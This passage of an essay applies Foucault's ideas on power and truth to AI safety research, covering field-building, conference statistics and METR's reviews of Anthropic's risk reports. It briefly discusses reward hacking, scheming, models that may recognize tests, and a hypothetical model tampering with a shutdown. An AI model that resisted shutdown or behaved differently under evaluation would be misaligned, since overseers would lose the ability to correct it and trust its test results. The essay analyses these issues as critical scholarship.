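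Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case at book length and brought it a much larger audience, but it was still philosophy. The following year Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be overpopulated, so Ng was calling the concern premature, which is a prediction about timing and could be wrong. Others objected to the topic more bluntly. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalled that researchers at four White House symposia on AI that summer often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared academics' suspicion with what people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". That suspicion comes close to treating the argument as the sign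 of a doctrine, so that the listener judges the person instead of answering the claim.

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated the worry in terms their field already used. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They listed five problems:

- avoiding side effects, when a system does its task but damages something else on the way;
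- avoiding reward hacking, when it earns its reward without doing the task;
- scalable supervision, when checking its work is too expensive to do often;
- safe exploration, when it could do harm by trying things out as it learns;
- distributional shift, when it meets conditions that differ from its training.

Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to ground concerns in real machine-learning research.

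The five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* met Foucault's conditions for entry into a discipline. Researchers could find them in existing systems, study them with existing methods and treat them as engineering problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025) say in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the paper put philosophical concerns into practical form. For instance, side effects correspond to Bostrom's paperclip scenario, and scalable supervision to the problem of overseeing a superintelligence.

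But the list does not include human extinction. A researcher can work on reward hacking and think the extinction argument is nonsense, so a conference can accept papers on reward hacking without accepting that argument. Modern botany similarly took up plants but left out their symbolic meanings. By contrast, Taylor (2016) used the language of machine learning too, but demanded solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any in existence.

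The claim that AI poses an existential risk took longer to be admitted as serious. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by remarking that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still describes AI safety as a nascent community, with regular workshops at the big conferences but no conference of its own. Even recently, conferences have mostly accepted the engineering work. Among the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found from 2020 to 2025, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), red-teaming (deliberate attacks on them) and alignment training account for 72%. Scheming and deception, control, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. That figure probably understates the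 research on these subjects, because many safety researchers post their work online and never submit it to a conference.

### How a community built the field

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked how people working on AI safety had become an epistemic community, meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their study describes the community's institutions and writings but does not test the community's claims. They traced its central ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk. When Ahmed presented the research at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, she named four places where the community forms and spreads its knowledge: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting,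 research papers, and prize competitions.

Foucault's procedures fit parts of this history rather well. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, resembles a society of discourse. Transformer reports that would-be members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. On LessWrong, moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and votes from established users count for more. Training programmes select speakers too. Applications to MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

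Money has been part of this process throughout. Ahmed and colleagues note that in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the publication that reported this figure.

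Ahmed and colleagues mainly criticise the community for fusing moral convictions with claims to knowledge, while its members carry both into companies, universities and government. They also object that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Ahmed has since become harsher. In the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China. Transformer warns that people in such a small circle may mistake groupthink for truth. A reader replied that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference and that the programme sponsors NeurIPS, the largest of them.

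Most of what Ahmed and colleagues describe isn't unique to AI safety. Cancer research also has career advice, prizes and rich donors, and we don't doubt its basic claims because of them. To show that these mechanisms distort what the AI safety community believes, a critic would have to find, for instance, that prize judges reward pessimistic forecasts over equally good optimistic ones.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced a journal issue on AI and power, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to constrain what computer scientists can say in print (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). A former OpenAI researcher gave some support for this, telling *Transformer* that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. That account doesn't show that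 industry simply promotes talk of danger.

### What the field now leaves out

Once a discipline has admitted a kind of claim, its members can keep other claims out. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers, looking for claims about harm to Black people and other social groups. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Safety papers also used a narrow range of evidence. About 94% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system.

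Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva counted a paper as safety only if it concerned misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe in highly capable systems, and classified most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds a measure that doesn't depend on the definitions. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others concern safety tools, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. The labels are reasonably reliable, but where a second model disagreed with them, a human reader upheld the original labels only 73% of the time.

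The absence in these numbers could have several causes. The researchers who studied the toxicity filters may have preferred to call their subject fairness, in which case nobody turned them away. The conferences haven't shut out work on social harm either. Ethics papers held steady at 5% to 7% of the total while safety grew, and about two thirds of them appeared at the same technical conferences. Safety and ethics researchers seem instead to form two groups that rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

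Practical obstacles are another possible cause. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why the field seldom studies human subjects. The biggest obstacles were time, funding and access to participants. But technical researchers also tended to value such studies less, an attitude that could become a rule about which claims are admitted as serious. The interviewees volunteered, so people who already liked this research are probably overrepresented among them.

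The field is less demanding about checks on its own results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With only ten papers and one reader, the study can't establish how common such checks are. If the pattern holds, the field expects researchers to admit uncertainty but not to have others check their results, so it may have published many disciplined errors like Schleiden's.

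### Whether the rules changed or the machines did

The rise of AI risk arguments has two obvious explanations. One is that the rules for what counts as a serious claim changed, as people restated the arguments in acceptable terms, donors paid for research, and forums and training programmes produced qualified speakers. The other is that AI systems changed in ways that made the arguments harder to dismiss. Researchers' acceptance reflects evidence if they changed their minds because they had watched models do what the arguments predicted, but it adds very little to the case if they did so because the topic had become fundable and respectable.

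The two explanations predict different timing. If changes in the rules for what counts as a serious claim caused the acceptance, it should rise after events such as the 2016 paper or FTX's funding in early 2022, whether or not a striking new model had just come out. If advances in AI systems caused it, acceptance should rise soon after the models that surprised people, especially ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and discussion should shift toward what those models could do.

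One test of the second prediction comes from LessWrong. Researchers collected 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They read a sample closely and found two ways of presenting the danger. Abstract posts were philosophical arguments about future superintelligence, while tangible posts were about how people could misuse existing models, for example to write malware. They then wrote 32 model sentences of each type and had a program assign every post to the type it resembled more. On 40 posts that three people had also classified, the program matched their agreed answer 85% of the time.

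After ChatGPT came out, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. Because many posts mixed the two types, the researchers repeated the analysis on a sliding scale, leaving out the posts that were hardest for the program to classify. The shift was a moderate 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4. The GPT-4 shift was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts. It is also hard to separate from the ChatGPT shift, because the period before GPT-4 includes the first months of ChatGPT.

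So the talk did turn toward existing systems at about the predicted time. But LessWrong regulars had taken AI risk seriously for more than a decade, so the forum can't show how outsiders came to do so. The posts also moved toward misuse by people, which is a different danger from loss of control, and most remained abstract. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of losing a major funder.

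The conference figures are more informative about outsiders. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, then to 4.0% in 2024. The 2016 restatement alone can't explain a jump that came eight years later. A delayed response to ChatGPT fits the timing better, since papers take months to write and review. But governments and companies were also setting up safety institutes and teams in 2023, which would have produced much the same increase.

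Both explanations are probably partly right, but about different things. ChatGPT probably explains much of why so many researchers took up safety problems after 2022, but they already had a respectable list of such problems in 2016. The new models also gave them something to study. Much of the red-teaming that Silva counted consists of attacks on language models, which nobody could have published before capable models existed. Mendel's successors needed a new object of study before they could argue about heredity, and in AI safety much of the new object was a commercial product.

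Peer reviews could distinguish between the two explanations better than dates can. ICLR, one of the conferences Silva counted, publishes its reviewers' reports, including those on rejected papers. If reviewers before 2022 objected to long-term risk as a subject and later stopped, the rules changed. If they instead asked for experiments that nobody could run until the machines changed, and authors later ran them, the rules stayed the same.

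## What power-knowledge means and how readers dispute it

A reviewer who rejects a paper judges its quality, but the decision also affects the author's career and what other researchers try next. Foucault thought that knowledge and control normally occur together like this. Early in *Discipline and Punish*, he argued that every power relation comes with a corresponding field of knowledge, and that all knowledge presupposes power relations and helps to create them. Readers still disagree about this thesis, mainly about what it implies for truth.

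Foucault's idea of power covered much more than government or force. In *Considerations on Marxism, Phenomenology and Power* (Foucault, Gordon and Patton, 2012), an interview recorded in 1978, he said he studied the practices by which some people get others to behave in a certain way, such as training, surveillance and the layout of a building. He refused to define power in general and said it "does not exist", meaning that there are only particular, unstable relations between people, which people often resist.

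### How the examination works

Foucault's best illustration of power-knowledge is the examination, which hospitals, schools and armies all developed. In *The means of correct training*, a chapter of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault (1977) described how it changed the hospital. In the seventeenth century a physician came to the hospital from outside, made quick and irregular inspections, and had little part in running it. In 1661 the Hôtel-Dieu in Paris asked its physician to visit every day. Eighteenth-century rules required visits of at least two hours, and in 1771 the hospital got a resident physician. By then doctors had patients under almost constant observation.

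Staff recorded what they observed in registers. Doctors could compare the entries to follow the course of a disease, see which treatments worked and notice the start of an epidemic. They could also calculate averages and see how far a patient departed from the usual course, which helped them decide whether to treat the patient, isolate them or send them away for faking illness. Staff then added what happened to the patient to the register, which improved the averages.

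Foucault said that this procedure turned each person into a "case", which gives a science something to study and is also "a hold for a branch of power". Doctors could collect the knowledge only because they could keep patients in bed and watch them. The knowledge then gave doctors more authority, first over the religious staff who had run the wards. All of this could have happened even if everyone was honest and the registers were accurate.

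Schools worked similarly. The École des Ponts et Chaussées, which trained engineers, held sixteen examinations a year. Pupils learned from them how they ranked, and teachers learned what pupils could do. Foucault thought that a science of teaching began there. He pointed out that the new institutions reversed an older pattern by keeping the most detailed records on the people with the least power. Earlier, kings had shown their power by displaying themselves, and chroniclers had recorded their lives, while hardly anyone wrote about ordinary people.

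### Why Foucault called power productive

Foucault concluded that we should stop describing power only as something that excludes, represses or conceals. "In fact, power produces", he wrote, and its products include individuals and what we can know about them. He did not mean this as praise, since an army that drills recruits produces obedient soldiers whether or not that is a good thing. In *Truth and Power* he asked why anyone would obey a power that only forbade things. He admitted that he had made the mistake of treating power as merely repressive in *The History of Madness*, where he had imagined a lively, talkative madness that psychiatry silenced.

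A critic who looks only for censorship in AI research will therefore miss much of how power shapes the field. A funder who has never blocked a paper may still have paid for the training programme, the benchmark and the first jobs in a new subject. Researchers in that subject then learn things that nobody would otherwise have found out, and those things may well be true.

The hospital example also helps explain why Foucault distrusted the notion of ideology, which assumes that ideology is opposed to truth, works through what people believe, and rests on an economic base. Hospital registers affected patients even when every entry was true, and a doctor could use a patient's file whatever the patient believed. Foucault also thought observation and record-keeping were part of the economy from the start. Large factories, for example, could not run without foremen who watched how people worked.

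### Four ways to read the thesis

In the interview *Truth and Power*, Foucault explained that by "truth" he meant the rules for separating true from false and the effects of power attached to the true, not the truths that people discover. But he also said that truth is "a thing of this world", that constraint produces it, and that it "is already power". These statements invite a different reading, which we can call the certification reading, that truth is whatever power certifies. Wolf reports in *Foucault's Ethics of Power* that the political theorist Michael Walzer read Foucault this way.

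On the more modest candidate reading, power helps to settle which claims can be candidates for truth, but not which candidates are true. Foucault said in *Truth and Power* that he was interested in what makes statements scientifically acceptable and hence "capable of being verified or falsified by scientific procedures". He gave Gordon and Patton the example of a modern doctor who opens a medical book from before about 1750 and can't even call it false, because doctors no longer recognize its objects. The same doctor might judge a book from the early nineteenth century to be between 70% and 95% false, which is possible only because doctors still recognize its objects and know how to check its claims. This is close to the distinction between being true and being "in the true". The candidate reading adds that relations of power, such as the doctor's control of the ward, helped to put in place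 the new rules for what can be judged true or false.

Joseph Rouse's *Power/Knowledge* (2006) gives what we can call the network reading, in which knowledge and power are both shifting alignments of practices. (This sense of "alignment" has nothing to do with AI alignment.) Wolf describes power in a similar way, using the example of a prison guard who has power over prisoners because the guard's role fits together with those of the warden, the prison doctor and the parole board. Prisoners have no such support, but they can change the situation by protesting together or by getting journalists to expose the warden. Knowledge can depend on a network too. A thermometer reading is useful evidence of fever because manufacturers calibrate thermometers, nurses take temperatures in the same way and doctors know what to do with the number. Foucault's text supports this reading well, since he wrote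 that disciplinary power is not something a person possesses and that it "functions like a piece of machinery".

Finally, on the interest reading, experts say what serves their interests or those of their employers. This is probably the most popular version outside universities. Foucault gave it some support in *Truth and Power*, where he agreed that experts serve the interests of the state or of capital, but he thought this was a bad reason to dismiss them politically. He also complained that people who analysed power only through economic interests had treated asylums and prisons as unimportant. The interest reading may be right about particular experts, but it is the weakest of the four as an account of what Foucault meant.

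Foucault denied that power and knowledge are the same thing. In an interview reprinted in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture*, Foucault (1988) said that he began to laugh whenever he read the thesis "Knowledge is power" attributed to him. He reasoned that if the two were identical, he would not have needed to study how they are related. This makes his view clear, but it is a weak argument that they differ, because people can study two things without knowing that they are the same. Astronomers, for example, studied the morning star and the evening star separately before they learned that both were Venus.

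In another interview in the collection, Foucault gave a better argument. Psychiatric confinement and medical hospitalization were closely related institutions with the same type of power structure. Confinement gave rise to psychiatry, whose scientific standing he doubted, while hospitalization gave rise to an anatomical medicine with far greater scientific potential. If similar forms of power can produce such unequal sciences, the form of power can't be what makes a science good. He described the relation between power and knowledge as one of conditions, not of identity or cause and effect. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since asylums and hospitals held different patients for different reasons, but it counts strongly against the certification reading.

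### Whether the thesis refutes itself

The best-known objection is that Foucault's thesis removes any reason to believe his own work. In *The Genealogical Writing of History*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1986) argued that if claims to truth are only effects of power, then so are Foucault's own. The thesis would then "destroy the foundation of validity of the research which it inspires".

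On the certification reading, a claim is true if and only if the ruling institutions certify it. If we apply this statement to itself, it is true only if those institutions certify it. They do not, because courts and scientific academies assume that a claim can be true before anyone has endorsed it, so the reading is false by its own standard. If the institutions changed their minds, it would become true, but only in the sense that they had endorsed it, which gives a doubter no reason to agree.

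Habermas also considered a way out that Foucault had tried. Foucault drew on knowledge that prisoners, patients and nurses had and that official sciences had dismissed, which was supposed to give his histories an advantage. Habermas replied that dismissed knowledge becomes the new official knowledge once it wins the argument. If validity is only an effect of power, neither kind of knowledge is more valid than the other.

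In *Foucault on freedom and truth*, first published in 1984, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (2012) noted that Foucault's histories read like criticism. They seem to show something that has gone wrong, and therefore some good that we could recover. According to Wolf, Taylor thought that freedom and truth were two of these goods and that Foucault rejected both. Taylor concluded that this position is incoherent, because the word "power" makes no sense without them. His point about truth is somewhat persuasive, because Foucault held that power succeeds only if it hides much of how it works, and nobody can reveal something hidden without saying something true about it.

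Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, replied to Taylor's charge that Foucault's account of power is incoherent. Taylor assumed that power is a constraint and freedom is its absence. Patton argued that Foucault did not use "power" as a term of criticism or treat it as the opposite of freedom, since power also forms the abilities and desires people act with. If Patton is right, Foucault could speak of power without promising an escape from it. But this answers only the half of Taylor's objection that concerns freedom.

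The objections about truth are much weaker against the candidate reading. A historian who says that power helped make certain claims testable is making a testable claim, since other historians can check the dates of the hospital's rules. Habermas could still answer that if power shaped the tests, it also shaped their results. But someone's motive for setting up a test doesn't determine its result, though people can rig one. For example, a hospital may start keeping registers to expel people who are faking, and then discover from them that a treatment doesn't work.

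Tiisala's *Power and Freedom in the Space of Reasons* supports the candidate reading. It locates power in the unstated rules for using concepts, which limit what people can think. Once somebody states such a rule, people can assess and revise it. On this view, criticism needs truth because the critic has to describe the rule correctly.

The network reading also avoids refuting itself, as long as the network includes instruments and the things they measure as well as people. If only social support counted, it would be the same as the certification reading. The interest reading avoids this problem when it is about particular experts, but it fails as a general reason for disbelieving experts, because their critics also have careers and books to sell.

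Habermas also asked why anyone should resist power instead of submitting to it, even if Foucault's descriptions are true. None of the four readings answers this question. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, points out that the charge of "crypto-normativity" (relying on values without admitting it) is really a range of objections. Freyenhagen thinks Foucault's work is useful where people accept existing power relations as if they were fixed and inevitable. That may explain what the work is good for, but it doesn't give readers a reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

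### Where AI risk research falls between psychiatry and physics

Foucault chose psychiatry because its links with power were easier to show than those of theoretical physics. He told Gordon and Patton that a political history of the theoretical sciences would certainly need different methods. Marxist historians had tried to give a materialist account of physics, but he found the results unconvincing because they soon became discussions of the hydraulic engineers of Florence.

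The difference could mean that power has less influence on physics, or only that its influence is harder to see. Each is probably true in some cases. Governments have had enormous influence on which parts of physics get money, most obviously with nuclear weapons. They have much less influence on the accepted value of the electron's mass, because laboratories in rival countries can measure it and have reason to correct each other. Psychiatry in the early nineteenth century had few such checks. When an asylum doctor declared someone mad, often the only check available was another doctor's opinion.

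Forecasts of an AI takeover are closer to psychiatry in this respect, and even harder to check, because forecasters of extinction have no patients to examine. Since listeners can check so little, they rely more on who is speaking, and power can have more effect on what they believe. Some forecasts are easier to test than others. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents extends to late 2027, and by then people will know much more about what such swarms can do. But the forecast could still have been right if no takeover has happened by then, because he spoke of what agents might be able to do.

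Experiments on existing models are closer to physics. In the training experiment by Tice and colleagues, the categories came from AI safety researchers, but the scores depended on what the models chose. Another laboratory with enough money could repeat the experiment. This is roughly what we would expect on the candidate reading.

However, an experiment gets this protection only if outsiders can repeat it. If a company tests a model that it has not released, other people have to take its word for the results, even when its methods are excellent. Some people also use experiments to make forecasts, arguing that a model which resisted shutdown in a test shows what a far more capable one would do in the world. No measurement settles whether that inference is right, but a researcher's reputation for careful experiments can make the forecast sound better supported than it is.

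### A company tests its own model

Suppose a company gives its new model a long task 1,000 times, and each time interrupts it with a notice that staff are about to shut it down. The model tampers with the shutdown in four runs. The company had set a limit of ten such runs, so it announces that the model is safe to release.

A company's testing of its own AI model has most of the features of Foucault's examination. Staff observe the model, keep records, compare it with earlier models and retrain it if it does badly. The main difference is that the company owns the model it examines and makes money if the model passes. The records can also give outsiders power over the company. If it has to hand them to a regulator, officials have a file on the company as well as the model, with averages and limits they can use against the company.

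The four readings predict different things about such a case.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | There is no fact about the model's safety beyond the verdict of whoever has the authority to give one | The model turns out to have been dangerous all along, and the company admits that its verdict was wrong when it gave it |
| Candidate | The company's position affects which dangers it tests for and what it accepts as a finding, but not how the model behaves in a given test | Evaluators with nothing at stake choose the same dangers and limits, or honest testers get different counts from the same test because of who they are |
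| Network | The verdict gains or loses authority as regulators, customers and evaluators change how they use it, even without new data | Its authority rises and falls only with new evidence about the model |
| Interest | The company sets looser limits or leaves out bad runs when a failure would cost it more | The company repeatedly publishes costly results that no outsider would have discovered |

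If a defender of the certification reading counts the company's admission of its mistake as just a new verdict replacing the old one, then no event could count against the reading, and no one could use it to predict anything about the model.

An experiment could separate some of the others. The company would give the same model to its own staff and to several outside groups. In the first round, everyone would run the shutdown test with the same instructions and scoring. If the company's staff counted four cases of tampering and the outsiders counted forty, the company's position would have affected the results more than the candidate reading allows, and somebody should check for selective reporting. In the second round, each group would choose its own tests. If the company tested for shutdown resistance and the outsiders mostly tested whether the model wrongly rejects job applicants, this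 would support the idea that a tester's position affects which claims get examined. It wouldn't prove the idea, because the groups might also differ in training and expertise.

The network reading is harder to test, since almost any change in a verdict's authority will coincide with a change in somebody's behaviour. Its defenders would have to say in advance which relationships matter. They could predict that customers will trust the verdict less if an outside evaluator loses access to the model, even if the result is still four runs in 1,000. But customers might also have good reason to trust it less, because the same number is weaker evidence without an outside check.

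The interest reading has a similar problem, because a company can benefit from either reassuring or alarming results. A frightening result may delay a release, but as Bristow and colleagues noted, talk of danger can also make a product seem powerful. A critic who attributes reassuring results to the wish to sell and alarming ones to the wish to impress can explain any result this way, and so has explained nothing. The critic needs to name the interest first, such as a contract the company will lose if the model fails, and then check whether the company reports fewer failures when such contracts are at stake. Studies of corporate safety language can show how companies describe their results, but this check requires the unpublished runs. Even if the company left out bad runs, we still wouldn't know how often the model tampers with a shutdown, only that four in 1,000 is probably too low.

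## Regimes of truth and the expert as a political figure

If outsiders can't repeat a company's tests, they need some other way to decide whether to believe the results. They might consider who checked the tests, what form the report takes, and what the company stands to lose if it is wrong. Foucault called arrangements of this kind a regime of truth. According to Lorenzini (2016), in *Daniele Lorenzini on On the Government of the Living*, Foucault introduced the phrase in *Discipline and Punish* and developed it in 1976, in a text that also closes *Truth and Power*. A society's regime of truth consists of:

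- the types of discourse that people accept and treat as true;
- the mechanisms and authorities by which they tell true statements from false ones;
- the means of sanctioning each;
- the techniques and procedures they value for finding the truth;
- the status of the people whose job is to say what counts as true.

Drug approval is a clear example of a regime of truth. A drug company submits trial reports, and a regulator decides whether they show that the drug works and can refuse a licence if they don't. Researchers value randomized trials above doctors' anecdotes, and the law gives the regulator's staff the last word. AI risk has a counterpart for each of these elements, but the penalties for error are newer and much less settled.

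Foucault added that truth "in societies like ours" has five traits: it takes a scientific form, is in economic and political demand, circulates widely, is controlled by a few institutions, and is openly contested. He offered all this as a hypothesis about whole societies, so the case of AI risk is only a small test of it.

### Scientific form, demand and circulation

Risk reports from AI companies look scientific. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has definitions, eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion together. If each of four independent pieces halved the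 odds, all four would cut them to a sixteenth. But the pieces may not be independent. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could undermine several at once, a possibility Anthropic lists among its limitations.

Reviewers also hold the reports to scientific standards. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from a model automating research was very low. METR criticized an internal survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but its review shows that a report can have scientific form without having adequate evidence.

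In *The Concept of Truth Regime*, Weir (2008) argues that writers who follow Foucault wrongly assume that modern truth is always scientific and always enhances power. She thinks several forms of truth coexist and sometimes compete. AI risk talk supports her point that modern truth is not always scientific. For example, people listen to a researcher who resigns in protest partly because they respect the sacrifice.

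The demand for estimates comes from both markets and governments. By late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and investors want to know what could go wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply by Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies. In it Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI. This demand doesn't determine the estimates, though. In August, when reassurance would have been convenient, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

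That rating circulated widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage of the August report led with it. In the article's view, the more serious news was a later section's disclosure that the company had not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' chats for eleven months. Reporters can fit a one-word rating into a headline more easily than a lapse that takes three paragraphs to explain. Foucault allowed for "strict limitations" on what circulates, and in AI the strictest are those companies impose on evidence.

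### What METR saw and the public did not

Foucault thought a few large institutions have dominant, though not exclusive, control over the production of truth. He named universities, the army, writing and the media. The companies that make AI are the most important institutions for AI risk, and his list has no place for companies like them.

In October 2026, three METR staff assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its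 methods would detect a higher risk.

The outside experts' reason matters at least as much as their verdict. Limited capability protects people only until someone builds a more capable model, whereas good safeguards might keep working. Someone who heard only that the experts agreed with the "low" rating could easily conclude that the safeguards had passed a test.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had no other inside information, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

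Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions, which is evidence that the company did not dictate them. However, if a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that the review existed. We therefore can't infer from published reviews how often companies suppress bad news, if they ever do.

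The terms soon changed. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential material, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence.

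A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

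Other assessments depend on companies too. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used internally. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary.

Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is a good one, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The evidence of bias is less clear. In its May, October and November reviews, METR disagreed with Anthropic about something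 important each time, but accepted that the risk was low or very low. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if the reviewers found it awkward to contradict people they know. Giving the same private material to reviewers without such ties would help distinguish these explanations.

### The November 2026 statement

The remaining trait Foucault describes is that truth is at stake in political debate and social struggle. The Center for AI Safety collected Amodei's signature for its 2023 warning about extinction. On 18 November 2026, it released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

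*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Some members of this mixed group doubt the danger of extinction, so the group can't be vouching for it, but they can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings. The statement also doesn't contradict METR, because Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the models that Anthropic had in July, while the signers were judging the company and what it is trying to build.

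In *Truth and Power*, Foucault described a battle over "the status of truth and the economic and political role it plays", rather than a battle on behalf of the truth. The dispute about Anthropic fits this description fairly well, because it is partly about whether a company deserves more trust, and more influence over the law, for presenting itself as the careful one.

All five traits fit AI risk, but they would also fit research on diet or vaccines, so the fit is weak evidence that Foucault identified anything distinctive. Control is the most useful trait here because it directs attention to the evidence that companies withhold.

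### From "it is true" to "therefore I submit"

Foucault revised the concept of a regime of truth in his 1980 lectures, *On the Government of the Living*. In *What is a 'Regime of Truth'?*, Lorenzini (2013) argues that the revision made subjectivity central to the concept. As Lorenzini explains in his later essay, Foucault now wanted to drop the notion of power-knowledge and study "government by the truth" instead. He redefined a regime of truth as whatever determines people's obligations toward the procedures that make truth manifest.

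Foucault reasoned that truth alone does not make people submit to it. When they do submit, they move from "it is true" to "therefore I submit", and nothing in the content of the truth supplies the "therefore". This move is often so familiar that nobody notices it. Foucault argued that even René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" requires a thinker who counts as sane, and the criteria for sanity have changed over time.

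This seems strained when applied only to belief. If I judge a proof sound, I have already accepted its conclusion and need no further commitment to submit to it. The argument is much stronger when applied to action. It also doesn't address what is true, which may help answer the old charge that Foucault was a relativist. *Regimi di verità foucaultiani e atti linguistici austiniani* (Ariano, 2023) examines Lorenzini's attempt, in his later book *The Force of Truth*, to defend Foucault against that charge.

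Suppose everyone agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 10%, and that pausing development for a year would cut it to 9%. They could still disagree about whether to pause. Some would think the pause worth almost any sacrifice. Others might reject it because it would delay new medicines, or because they think no government has the right to impose it.

A duty to obey the forecaster is even harder to derive. A volcanologist who correctly predicts an eruption still can't order an evacuation, because the law gives that power to the mayor. An estimate of the danger also doesn't show that the institute that produced it should get the funding.

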